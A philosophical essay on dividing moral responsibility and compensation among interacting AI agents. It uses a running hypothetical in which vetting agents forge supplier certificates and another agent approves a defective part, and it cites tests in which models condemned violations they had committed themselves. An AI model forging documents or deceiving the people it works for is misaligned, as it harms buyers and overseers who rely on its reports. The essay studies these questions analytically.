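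If A and B are separate agents, neither seems to be at fault, because A knew the use but not the limit and B knew the limit but not the use. Yet the organization had all the information it needed to see the danger. This gap in responsibility remains under the model division, which groups B with C and leaves A alone. The memory division may remove it, because it treats A and B as one agent that had both figures. Whether there is a gap at all therefore depends on which of the two tied divisions is used.

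{A,B} may still not have known that the part would fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists several states that might satisfy the knowledge condition, including beliefs, degrees of belief and the mere capacity to have them. If responsibility requires an actual belief, merging A and B does not produce a responsible agent, because neither component ever concluded that the part would fail. Similarly, a person can know that the shop closes at five and that it is now six, but still set out for the shop because they haven't put the two facts together.

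If the capacity to form the belief is enough, it matters whether A could have reached B's entry when it approved the purchase. A language model responds to the text that the surrounding software gives it for that step, so an entry that the software never loads does not affect the decision. If A could have found the entry with a routine search, the case that {A,B} was in a position to know is much stronger. Shared memory alone does not amount to knowledge, which also weakens the verdict on {A,B} in the original case. B knew that it had forged a certificate, but that knowledge may not have been available in the step that approved the purchase.

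Investigators can learn from the software and its logs what A was able to read, and the answer doesn't depend on the division into agents. The division may still affect what we expect of A. Someone who forgets to check their own notes is careless, but someone who doesn't search a colleague's files usually isn't. If {A,B} is one agent, B's entry is that agent's own note and failing to read it looks like a lapse, but if the entry belongs to another agent, A may have had no duty to look for it.

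Someone can also be responsible for a harm because of what they did earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls responsibility derivative when a person did not meet the conditions for it at the time of the harm but did at some suitable earlier point. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is to blame for having driven drunk. If an engineer at North set up A's approval step to skip B's entries and understood the risk, we can trace responsibility to that decision without settling whether A and B are one agent.

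### Higher duties for people in organizations

Miller argues that most apparent gaps in responsibility disappear once we recognise how much members of an organization owe to other people. A manufacturer that buys a million parts must take account of a one-in-a-million chance of failure that a driver buying one replacement could ignore. Members whose decisions have effects on that scale must investigate more than they would have to if they were acting alone. Miller calls members with enough knowledge and authority to change the organization's rules its caretakers, and they must also ensure that its procedures are sound.

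In the ignition switch case, Miller blames the senior engineer, who did not reconsider despite a colleague's objections, and the people who set up a review with only three engineers, a majority vote and no room for a dissenting opinion. Blaming them does not require the company itself to be a moral agent, which theories of group agency disagree about. Miller also thinks that blaming the company would do less good, since a company can't feel moral pressure apart from its members, and that passing its blame down to all of them would be unfair. In one version of the case, the engineer who objected keeps protesting until the company demotes her, but she would still share the blame if it were passed down to every member.

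Miller extends the argument to AI, claiming that the duties of those who design and release artificial agents at least partly close the gap that such agents create. In the case of the two temperatures, someone at North decided that A could approve parts without comparing their limits with their intended use. That person is a caretaker whether the investigators prefer the memory division or the model division, so the reply works well when the people behind the system are easy to count. Skerker, however, argues in *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual* that members' responsibility for a collective action depends on their intention to contribute to it, which would excuse anyone at North who merely failed to think about temperatures.

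The reply is weaker when it assigns duties to the components themselves. Suppose A's role includes checking B's work, and A fails to do so. If A and B are separate agents, A was negligent. If they are one agent, B's work had no independent reviewer, and the fault is a design error by whoever made B's reviewer part of the same agent as B.

It is also possible that no human was careless. Van de Poel and Sand point out that we may be unable to discover some risks of new technologies, including AI, before they materialise. In Miller's example from aviation, an airline may have an excuse if an aeroplane crashes because of a combination of factors that nobody had expected, but if another crashes for the same reason, someone has probably been careless. By this standard, the first companies whose vetting agents forged documents may have had an excuse. Now that Li and colleagues have published evidence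 of similar conduct, companies that deploy such agents have a much weaker one.

### Deciding in advance who will answer

Thompson came to think that blaming individuals, even when done well, has a limit. The damage from a large oil spill or a banking crisis may exceed what the people involved could fairly answer for, even all together. Blaming the people who designed the organization doesn't solve this, because its design is usually also the work of many hands over many years. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), and at greater length in 2017, Thompson therefore proposes naming particular people in advance as overseers, who would monitor the organization's structure and change it, or recommend changes, when it proves defective. If they fail to do this, we will know whom to blame the next time harm occurs, even if many others contributed to it.

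Overseers need both independence and knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know an organization best tend to be close to those who run it. Thompson's example is the regulator of offshore drilling before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. It had the conflicting tasks of promoting the industry and keeping it safe, and its officials were too friendly with the companies. The government later split the regulator into three. Thompson admits the irony of answering a problem of many hands by adding more people, but they would have a precisely defined responsibility for oversight only.

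Most of this still applies when the division into agents is unsettled, because overseers are responsible by appointment. An overseer at North would answer for A's approvals however the boundary dispute was resolved. But Thompson also wants investigators to separate individual errors from structural defects, so that the overseers know what to change. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for writing that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it. In the case of the two temperatures, the failure is a structural defect if A and B are two agents, because the organization did not pass information between its members, but an individual error if they are one agent, which overlooked something it had written down.

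An overseer can often ignore this difference, since in either case the repair is to make A read B's entries. The difference matters more when the overseer has to choose between replacing a faulty agent and redesigning the organization around it. Replacing B would do little good if the fault lay in weights that B shares with C.

Roles that change while the system runs are a more serious threat. Someone with a duty to oversee "the vetting agents" may not know what that covers once B starts copies of itself or A takes on some of the vetting. It would be safer to define the duty by something a company can check, such as every process that runs under its account. Even then, North's overseer would be responsible for A and South's for B and C, and each might assume that the other was overseeing the link from B to A's memory. Thompson describes a similar weakness in the oversight of offshore drilling,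 where several agencies shared the task and none had overall authority. He suggests that overseers of equal rank consult regularly and follow rules on whose decision prevails when they disagree. North and South could agree on such rules for the memory link in their contract before anyone works out whether B belongs with A or with C.

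## Responsibility of groups inside groups and groups that share members

An overseer answers for an organization because they were appointed to. An organization can answer for itself only if it is an agent that can bear responsibility, and Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* is a well-known account of how a group could be one. But if a whole organization can be responsible, perhaps a team inside it can be too, or each of two teams that share a member. Several agents may then be to blame for a single forged certificate.

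### What makes a group fit to be held responsible

*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) applies the same low standard of agency to people, groups and machines. Even a thermostat can count as an agent, since it registers the temperature and acts to bring it to a target.

Fitness to be held responsible requires more. List treats three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. First, the agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and to act on those judgments. Second, it must have the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to that information. Third, it must have real alternatives and control over which one it takes, so that the choice depends on its own beliefs and goals rather than on a fluke in one of its parts.

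A company can meet the first condition through its procedures, for instance by letting an ethics board veto contracts. List sees no conceptual reason why future robots couldn't meet all three conditions. An AI organization might meet the first as a company does, if one component reviewed the ethics of each purchase and could block it. But the review would have to affect what the organization does. In Li and colleagues' tests, models condemned violations they had committed themselves, so being able to judge conduct does not guarantee acting on the judgment.

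A group's judgment can also differ from that of every member. List uses a standard example of a three-judge court, where the defendant is liable for breach of contract only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
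| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

If the court votes on the first three questions and derives its verdict from the answers, it finds the defendant liable, although every judge thinks he isn't. More generally, a group that wants consistent judgments on connected questions can't always follow the majority on each. Components could produce the same result. If A, B and C voted separately on whether a part was genuine, strong enough and affordable, and each objected on a different point, the organization would buy a part that every component would have rejected.

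The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that talk of a group's beliefs is only a metaphor for what all or most of its members believe. The court is a counterexample, since no judge holds the court's view. List also points out that economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents, and that some international relations theorists treat states the same way. He argues that if our best explanations need group agents, we have at least provisional grounds to think group agents are real. This argument is weaker for an AI organization, because an engineer with full logs might be able to explain a purchase by what each component did.

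Another objection is that a group acts only through its members, so its responsibility must reduce to theirs. List replies that a person also acts only through muscles and a brain, yet nobody blames the cerebellum for what the person does. The group's action depends on what its members do, but it is not their action. Members may still be responsible for their own part in it, but their shares, like those of the people behind an AI system, need not add up to full responsibility for the action.

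An individualist can resist all of this by holding that only human beings are responsible. On that view, it hardly matters how we divide A, B and C into agents, because any blame goes to the people who built and ran them.

### A responsible team inside a responsible organization

Suppose that {B,C} and the whole organization, {A,B,C}, both meet List's conditions. List considers a similar human case, in which another agent does the work of a person's cerebellum. The person as a whole would still be the one who acted. By the same reasoning, the organization bought the defective part even if {B,C} is also an agent, and {B,C} may have to answer separately for the forgeries.

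Both levels may not be able to qualify at once. De Haan (2023), in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, argues that an agent can have moral duties only if no other agent can override its goals at will. He imagines a man with a device in his brain that lets a neuroscientist block any change of intention. The man sets out in a boat that he knows is leaking oil, because the neuroscientist won't let him change his mind. Later the neuroscientist lets him switch to a better way of cleaning up the spill. De Haan thinks it would still be unfair to hold the man to moral duties, because whether he responds to reasons is not up to him.

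If the larger organization can rewrite the goals of {B,C} whenever it likes, {B,C} has no duties of its own to breach, and only the organization can be a candidate for blame. But presumably South's engineers can also rewrite the instructions of B and C, and North's engineers can rewrite those of A. De Haan is writing about groups of people, and applying his condition strictly to software might leave no AI agent with any duties. The condition concerns arbitrary interference, so agents may still have duties if their operators can change their goals only by an agreed procedure.

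If both levels do qualify, it may seem that we are counting the same responsibility twice. The argument for this has two premises:

1. {B,C} and the whole organization are both responsible for the damage.
2. Every harm carries a fixed amount of responsibility, which the responsible parties divide among themselves.

So the more responsible {B,C} is, the less responsible the organization can be, and if {B,C} is fully responsible, the organization is not responsible at all.

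The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected the second premise in 1985, and it is now known as the "pie fallacy". Suppose two gunmen fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim. Each is as responsible for the death as a lone killer would have been. If responsibility were divided like a pie, each gunman would be less responsible because the other also fired.

The case is less clear if the victim was unusually tough and only the two bullets together could kill. Zimmerman thought each gunman was still fully responsible. One can also argue that each is less responsible, since neither shot was enough to kill. But that reduction would be just as large if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and fired by itself, so it doesn't come from sharing guilt with another person. On either view, each person's responsibility depends on their own connection to the harm.

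The forged certificates combine the two kinds of case. Either certificate was enough once A approved the purchase, so C's forgery does not reduce B's responsibility. B's certificate could cause damage only with A's approval, which might reduce B's responsibility somewhat, but the reduction would be the same if A were a simple script that nobody could blame.

The same holds between levels. Suppose a man kills for a terrorist organization on his own initiative, unaware that it expelled him the day before. If he had still been a member, the organization might have been responsible too, but he would have done the same thing with the same intention, so it is hard to see why his own responsibility would have been smaller. Likewise, {B,C} is no less to blame for the forgeries because a larger agent contains it.

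Compensation is different because the loss sets the total. If {B,C} and the whole organization each paid the full €800,000 in damage, the victims would receive €1.6 million. A court could make each party liable for the full sum, but any payment by one would have to reduce what the other owed. The second premise is therefore true for compensation.

Avoiding double payment does not determine which level should pay, and the choice can matter a great deal to the companies. If {B,C} pays, the whole bill goes to South, but if the organization pays and the two companies split the cost evenly, each owes €400,000. Courts face a related choice when a parent company and its subsidiary are both involved in a harm.

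Punishment is harder to classify. Two gunmen who each fire a fatal shot may each deserve a full sentence. But Pummer, in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, describes a repentant murderer who divides into two people, and asks whether the deserved punishment multiplies too. It would be strange if one murder now warranted twice as much punishment. This worry is more pressing for nested agents, because their punishments can fall on the same components. If a regulator suspended {B,C} for a month and then the whole organization for another month, B and C would be suspended for two months for the same forgeries. By running the suspensions at the same time, the regulator could condemn both agents without doubling the penalty.

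### A sanction on a shared component

Suppose {A,B} and {B,C} are both agents at the same time, instead of belonging to rival divisions. A regulator fines each agent €100,000, and each fine is split equally between that agent's two components. The shares of A and C are then €50,000 each and B's is €100,000, so North pays €50,000 and South pays €150,000.

This may be fair if there were two offences and B took part in both. A person who sits on two boards may have to answer for misconduct on each. But if both fines are for the certificate that B forged, B's share is double only because B belongs to two agents. It would be better to count the wrongful acts first and then ask which agents performed them.

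Other sanctions can't be divided this way. Suppose A and B use their shared memory to hide a late delivery from North's auditors, while B and C vet suppliers honestly. The regulator punishes {A,B} by suspending B. The pair {B,C} then loses half its components, although it did nothing wrong as a pair.

Something similar happens when a court jails a bookkeeper who falsified one firm's accounts but worked honestly for another. The second firm suffers, as prisoners' families do, but we don't usually think such side effects make a just punishment unjust. The suspension is less clearly a side effect for {B,C}, because the regulator has suspended one of the group's own components, whereas a prisoner's family stays outside the prison.

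### Innocent parts of a guilty person

Philosophers have debated a version of this problem in which the overlapping beings are parts of a single life. Suppose a woman steals a painting at 30 and goes to prison at 50. According to four-dimensionalism, a common theory of time, a person's life has parts that cover different periods, as a road has parts that cover different places. One part of the woman's life runs from her fortieth birthday to her death. It has all the thoughts and feelings she has in those years, but it did not exist when she stole the painting.

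In *Surviving Death, Again*, Johnston (2024) calls these shorter-lived, person-like things *personites*. He raised the problem in a 2010 book, and the philosopher Eric Olson independently published a version of it the same year.

The argument that personites matter morally compares the thief's personite with a second woman, who comes into existence fully formed at 40 with the thief's memories and character and lives exactly as the thief does from then on. This woman would be a person, and her interests would count for their own sake. The personite is just like her in itself and differs only in being the continuation of an earlier life. Moral status seems to depend on what something is like in itself, not on what came before it, so the personite has moral status too. Yet it goes to prison for a theft that happened ten years before it existed. Every other personite that began after the theft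 is also punished for something that happened before it existed. *The existence of personites* (Eklund, 2019) quotes Johnston's conclusion that punishment is "always collective punishment".

Eklund considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to say that personites share the person's preferences and so consent to whatever the person decides, but a personite that began after the theft had no say in it. Another is to refuse to count the same suffering twice, but that leaves open whether to count it as the guilty person's or an innocent personite's. A third is to point out that personites depend on persons for their existence, but Eklund observes that pain may be what matters morally even if it depends on events in the nervous system.

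Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, accepts that the argument works if people are long stretches of life, but thinks they are momentary stages. On this view, the prisoner is a single stage, and "she stole a painting" is true of her because an earlier stage with the right connection to her stole one. A personite is a series of stages, so it is unlike any possible person, and the comparison with the second woman fails. Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, objects that the problem can be restated. If a person and a shorter-lived animal in the same body are the same stage, the animal also has moral status, and in some contexts we can truly say that it bears a burden and never gets the benefit.

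Kaiserman's reply, whatever its merits for people, can't be used for {A,B} and {B,C}, because it depends on persistence through time. The two pairs share B even at a single moment, so dividing their histories into moments still leaves two overlapping pairs.

*Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) shows that the personite argument has a counterpart at a single moment. All of a cat called Tibbles except the tail is exactly like a possible cat that has no tail. If being a cat depended only on what a thing is like in itself, that part of Tibbles would also be a cat. So would Tibbles without a whisker or a paw, and there would be many cats where we count one.

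Kowalczyk limits what we can infer from likeness. If one thing has a property such as being a cat or having moral status, an exact duplicate must have it too, unless the duplicate is part of something larger that has it. The thief's personite is part of a person, so its likeness to the second woman doesn't show that it has moral status. Kowalczyk isn't sure this is the right restriction. A misshapen cat, for instance, could have a duplicate inside a well-formed cat. The duplicate would not be a misshapen cat, but the rule implies that it would be, because the larger cat isn't misshapen and so the exception doesn't apply.

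This reply does not depend on time, and it also applies to nested agents. If the whole organization is a responsible agent, we can't conclude that {B,C} is also one merely because an independent pair just like {B,C} would be a responsible agent. We would need other evidence, such as signs that {B,C} makes and follows its own judgments. Kowalczyk's rule does not rule out all nested agents. Johnston imagines onion-like creatures with twenty-one layers, each with a separate conscious life, and Kowalczyk agrees that the inner layers could matter morally.

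But the reply doesn't help when agents overlap but neither contains the other, as with {A,B} and {B,C}. If {A,B,C} is not itself an agent, neither pair is part of a larger agent, so the restriction never applies. A rule that counts only the largest agents would fail for the same reason, since it would count both pairs.

Kowalczyk also argues that ordinary ethics could survive even if personites did have moral status. We could ask whether the person in prison has the right psychological connection to the person who stole the painting, rather than whether they are the same being. The personite has that connection, so it is not simply a bystander. For components that exist at the same time, we would need some other connection. If it is shared memory, B's guilt spreads to A, and if it is a shared model, B's guilt spreads to C. The same disagreement produced the tie between the memory division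 and the model division.

Russo and Montminy (2024), in *On the Moral Problems Raised by the Existence of Personites*, take a related approach, arguing that properties such as having committed a crime belong primarily to stages and only derivatively to the longer-lived things that contain them. The stage in prison has the property of having stolen a painting because it is connected to the stage that stole it. The personite contains the stage in prison, so it has the property too and is not innocent, even though it didn't exist when the painting was stolen.

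Noonan finds this unconvincing for punishment. When someone studies now for a later reward, Russo and Montminy can say that the short-lived student gets what it wants when the reward comes, even if someone else enjoys it. But a personite that begins after a crime has no such wish that the law could satisfy. It remembers the crime vividly, but Noonan doubts that memory is enough to make its suffering just.

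*More Temporal Properties, More Temporal Problems* (Soriani and Tullio, 2026) raises a different difficulty. Suppose a criminal divides into two people, one of them serves five years in prison, and the two then merge. The merged person seems to have served five years by two routes, one directly through the prisoner and one through the other branch. Unless Russo and Montminy can explain why this is only one punishment, their account may credit the merged person with two. Soriani and Tullio are right that the account needs a rule for such cases, and a sensible one would count the years in prison, however many routes lead to them. Such cases may become common with AI components, since engineers can copy a component and later merge the copies' memories.

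The idea that wrongdoing belongs first to the smallest bearer also applies to components that exist at the same time. If B forged a certificate, {A,B} and {B,C} both contain the forger, so neither can claim to be uninvolved when the regulator suspends B. The idea helps less when A did something wrong and the regulator suspends B for belonging to {A,B}. To deal with people who divide, Russo and Montminy add the condition that a deed outside a being's own stages counts as that being's only if the stage that did it is connected to all of those stages. Applied to components, this means A's deed belongs to {B,C} only if A has the right connection to both B and C. A is connected to B through shared memory but not to C, so {B,C} is innocent, yet suspending B still penalizes it.

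How much this matters depends on what {B,C} is. A personite in prison feels everything the prisoner feels, which is why its innocence is troubling. List thinks that groups of people, even if they are responsible agents, have no experiences of their own and therefore no rights for their own sake. Any rights they have must serve beings that do matter in themselves. If the same is true of {B,C}, then suspending B wrongs no one merely by harming {B,C}, and the regulator should consider the people who rely on it, such as South's customers and the staff who must do the vetting by hand. If B could suffer, its suffering would be a reason for restraint, but it would count only once, however many agents B belonged to.

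## How formal measures of responsibility depend on the list of agents

A regulator that fines or suspends components has to decide how much each one contributed to the harm. Several formal measures quantify this, but they all start from a list of agents, so they don't remove the need to settle which components form an agent. If the list changes, the numbers can change too, even when every component's behavior stays the same. In the forged certificates case, moving from one tied division to the other can double South's bill.

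### Causal models

A causal model uses variables to describe a situation and equations to show how some variables depend on others. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) uses the example of a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't, let M be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and let F be 1 if the forest burns. If either the lightning or the match is enough, then F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, then F = min(L, M). To find out what would have happened without the match, we set M to 0, ignore whatever made the arsonist drop it, and work out F again.

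In the forged certificates case, let A be 1 if A approves the purchase, let B and C be 1 if those components forge a certificate, and let D be 1 if the damage occurs. Then:

D = min(A, max(B, C))

All three components acted, so D is 1. The equation contains everything the investigators know about how the damage happened, but it doesn't specify how many agents there were.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, supply this information with a function that assigns each action to an agent. For a committee of five, it assigns each vote to the member who cast it. They take the function as given, which is harmless for a committee, since nobody doubts who the members are. For A, B and C, however, choosing the function means choosing how to divide them into agents. They also limit the model to one action per agent, so we would have to recode the two forgeries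 as a single action before treating {B,C} as one agent.

The list of agents also affects how hard it would have been to prevent the harm. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to do so and therefore overfishes too. No fisherman believes that holding back would save the fish, so a measure that considers them one at a time finds almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure the blame of a group:

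group blame = (fall in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

The fall in probability is how much less likely the group could have made the outcome by coordinating, and the extra cost is what coordinating would have required. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it sets how much they matter. Blame is high if the fishermen could easily have agreed on a limit and low if no two of them speak the same language.

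B and C are in a similar position, because neither could have prevented the damage alone. If they are two agents who cannot communicate, the pair gets little or no blame on this measure. But if they are one agent, the usual assumption is that it can settle on its own actions with no effort beyond the actions themselves. Friedenberg and Halpern make this assumption to show that their measure agrees with an earlier one for single agents. The pair could then get full blame, although B and C are no better able to coordinate than before.

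### How close each party was to being decisive

The best-known measure of this kind comes from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*. A party's *degree of responsibility* is 0 if its action was not a cause of the outcome. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the party's action decisive, meaning that changing it alone would change the outcome. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

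When we count three separate agents, A's degree of responsibility is 1, because there would have been no damage without its approval. B becomes decisive only if we change what C did, so k is 1 and B's degree is 1/2. C's degree is also 1/2, for the same reason.

These degrees add up to 2 because the measure does not divide up a fixed total. But the measure also doesn't fit Zimmerman's view of the two gunmen, since it gives each of them 1/2 when either bullet would have been enough, while it gives a lone killer 1. The degree is better read as a measure of causal importance than of blame. Chockler and Halpern say that it leaves out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter to moral judgment.

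If we instead treat B and C as one agent that makes a single choice whether to forge, that agent is decisive, so its degree is 1. For the same forgeries, B and C each had a degree of 1/2 as separate agents.

If we merge A and B instead, {A,B} also has a degree of 1, because it could have withheld the approval. C's degree depends on how much detail we keep about the options of {A,B}. Suppose we keep all four: forge and approve, approve without forging, forge without approving, or do neither. C's certificate would have been decisive if {A,B} had approved without forging, so one change is enough to make C decisive, and C's degree is 1/2. But if we describe {A,B} as having only two options, doing both or doing neither, no change makes C decisive. C's degree falls to 0, and it no longer counts as a cause.

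Halpern describes the same effect in an election with two voters, who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and both support the winner. If they can't split their blocks, only the voter with 8 votes is a cause of the victory. If they can, that voter could divide its votes 4–4, which would make the other voter decisive, so the voter with 3 votes has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Keeping all four options seems right for {A,B}, because the logs record forging a certificate and approving a purchase as separate steps. C's degree would then be the same whether or not A and B form one agent, but even this depends on the exact formula. Halpern calls the definition "naive" and mentions variants, including one that counts how many of the possible changes would make a party decisive. Under that variant, the voter with 3 votes would get 3/8, because three of the eight other ways the larger voter could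 have voted make the smaller one decisive. C would get 1/3, because only one of the three other things {A,B} could have done makes C decisive.

Halpern accepts that the answer depends on the model and counts this as an advantage, because it focuses the argument on which model describes the world better. This is a good reply when people disagree about a fact, such as how wet the wood was, but it helps less here because the tie between the two divisions doesn't come from a disagreement about the facts.

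### Dividing €800,000

Compensation requires shares that add up to the whole bill. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the standard way to calculate them. Let v(S) be 1 if the actions of a set of components S are enough for the damage when all the others behave properly, and 0 if they aren't. For n components, the share of component i is the sum, over every set S that leaves i out, of:

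|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of components in S. The bracket is what i adds by joining S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the components arrive in random order. Each component's share is therefore the proportion of arrival orders in which it completes the damage.

The *Owen value*, from 1977, extends this to parties sorted into groups. It uses only the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes it as a two-step process that first divides the total between the groups, then each group's share among its members. The groups must not overlap, so the Owen value can't be used if {A,B} and {B,C} are both agents.

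Three components can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Completes the damage | B and C adjacent (model division) | A and B adjacent (memory division) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | Yes | Yes |
| A, C, B | C | Yes | No |
| B, A, C | A | No | Yes |
| B, C, A | A | Yes | No |
| C, A, B | A | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | A | Yes | Yes |

A completes the damage in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. Under the model division, four orders remain, of which A completes two, B one and C one. Under the memory division, four orders also remain, but A completes three of them, B one and C none. If each company pays for its own components, the bills are as follows:

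| How we count the agents | A | B | C | North pays | South pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | €533,333 | €266,667 |
| Model division | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Memory division | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | €600,000 | €200,000 |

The choice between the two tied divisions determines who pays €200,000. Under the memory division, B also pays a quarter of the damage and C pays nothing, although they did the same thing. This is because {A,B} can cause the damage without C. If we treat the whole organization as one agent, all six orders are allowed again, and the shares are the same as for three separate agents.

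The Shapley value is appealing largely because it is provably the only rule that meets certain reasonable conditions. Friedenberg and Halpern use three: the shares must add up to the group's total, renaming the agents must not change anything, and an agent that contributes more to every group in one scenario than in another must not get a smaller share in the first. The renaming condition doesn't cover merging two agents into one, so these conditions allow an agent's share to change when the number of agents changes.

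Some philosophers would reject the first condition, at least for blame. In 1968 David Cooper compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient accounts for a fixed part of it. This objection is less of a problem for compensation. Friedenberg and Halpern mention work by Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to cases where each wrongdoer's damage depends on what earlier wrongdoers did. The results fitted some earlier court decisions well.

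But neither value measures fault. When we count the agents separately, A gets the largest share because its approval was indispensable, although its only failing was not checking. A court that cared mainly about wrongdoing would have reason to increase the forgers' shares.

### Recent measures also take the agents as given

Researchers have extended these ideas to systems with chance, strategy and learning. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so they would still have crashed with probability 0.12. That leaves 0.88 of responsibility to divide between them. To measure a set of agents' contribution,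 Mu and Najib assume that all other agents do their best to prevent the crash. The Shapley value then assigns 0.64 to the first car, which was better able to stop, and 0.24 to the second. If one program had driven both cars, it would have received the whole 0.88. With A, B and C as three separate agents, this method gives the same 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 as before, but it too begins with a fixed set of agents.

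*MACIE* (2025), which explains the collective behaviour of trained agents, also applies the Shapley value to a fixed list of agents. It measures the contribution of a set of agents by having its members follow their learned policies while all the others follow a baseline policy.

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) turns causal models into games in which agents choose strategies. It takes as given which variables belong to agents. Its main example treats a car's obstacle detector, driving assistant and human driver as three separate agents, but an engineer could just as well treat the detector and the assistant as one agent.

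Under a newer definition of cause, which keeps the rest of the world as it actually was, A's approval is a cause by itself, but the two forgeries are a cause only together. The definition only finds the smallest sets of actions that would have had to be different. Two gunmen who had never met would form such a set too, so the result doesn't show that the facts select the model division. And if we merge A and B, C is no longer part of any cause, because {A,B} could have prevented the damage alone.

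*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) contains an earlier example with a similar result. Four leaders visit a king. Two carry 1 and 3 grams of poison, and two carry 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of one cancels a gram of the other, but a surplus of 4 grams of either is fatal. All four put their pills in the king's wine, and he dies from the surplus antidote. Yazdanpanah and colleagues hold a group responsible if it could have prevented the death, given what its members knew, and no smaller group within it could have. Four groups are therefore responsible: the leader with 5 grams together with any one of the others, and those three others together. If the two leaders with antidote were one person with two names, that person could have saved the king without help, and the two leaders with poison would no longer belong to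 any responsible group.

Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024), in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, come closest to letting the list vary. They look for the parts of a program that matter most to whether it reaches a forbidden state. Each "actor" controls some of the program's states, and no two actors control the same state. They draw up the list of actors by the program's modules, by the values of chosen variables, or by the program's actions. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie control the switches that lead a train into a station. Alice can keep the train away from a closed platform alone, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. Their shares of responsibility are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as those of A, B and C, because A could likewise have prevented the damage alone, and B and C only together.

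A single program can therefore have several lists of actors. But Baier and colleagues choose the list that suits the question, such as which module or which instruction is at fault, and keep it fixed while they calculate. They don't consider what to do when two lists give conflicting answers to the same question, which is the problem facing the investigators who must choose between the memory division and the model division.

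Game theorists have also studied games in which grouping affects what a set of players can achieve. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013) describes one type, dating from 1963, in which a group's worth depends on how everyone else is grouped. Such a game could represent a case in which B and C do more harm as a unit than as separate agents, but it would not determine whether they are a unit.

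All of these works take the list of agents as given. Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" may come closest to allowing for doubt about it, since it averages a party's degree of responsibility over the situations that the party thought possible before it acted. But they designed it for cases where the party itself is uncertain, such as a doctor who doesn't know a drug's side effects, and not for cases where investigators don't know how many agents there are.

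### More forgers, smaller bills

Suppose South runs n copies instead of two. Each forges a certificate, and any one certificate is enough. If we count every copy separately, A is equally likely to arrive in any of n + 1 positions. A copy completes the damage only when A arrives first, since otherwise a certificate already exists when A approves. South's total share is therefore 1/(n + 1), and North bears the rest.

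With one forger, South pays half, or €400,000. With two it pays €266,667, with nine €80,000, and with ninety-nine €8,000. Each extra forger shifts more of the bill from South to North. South wouldn't have to plan this, because a supplier that runs many copies to save time would get the same reduction. Chockler and Halpern's measure has a similar problem, since it gives each of n redundant forgers a degree of responsibility of only 1/n.

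Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study copying in markets for training data, where a seller can offer the same data under several names. In their games, each contribution adds less the larger the set it joins. They prove that a player paid its Shapley value never loses by splitting into two copies, and may gain. Our case is not one of these games, because a certificate does nothing until A approves, and here copying makes the share smaller. But both South and a data seller may have a reason to copy, because South wants a small share of a bill and the seller wants a large share of a payment.

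Copying would raise South's bill in a case more like theirs. Suppose a purchase goes through automatically as soon as any certificate arrives, and South and a rival supplier each forge one. Each pays half. If South runs two forgers instead of one, there are three equal contributors, and South pays two thirds. Whether copying lowers or raises a company's bill therefore depends on how the harm came about.

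Switching to another formula, the Banzhaf value, doesn't solve the problem. It averages a party's contribution over all sets of the other parties, weighting each set equally. Han and colleagues prove that a player's total stays the same when that player makes one copy of itself. South's total is indeed 1/2 with either one or two forgers, but it falls to 3/8 with three and about 1/100 with ten. Banzhaf values also need not add up to 1. With two forgers, A has 3/4 and B and C have 1/4 each, for a total of 5/4. If we scale these down to cover the bill exactly, South pays 40%, compared with 50% when it has one forger.

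### Grouping components by their owner

One remedy is to count all of a company's components as one group. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) cites a proof that a group's total under the Owen value equals the Shapley value it would have as a single player. If South is one group and North is another, each has a half share, however many copies South runs. Each of South's n copies has a share of 1/(2n), but that division matters only within South.

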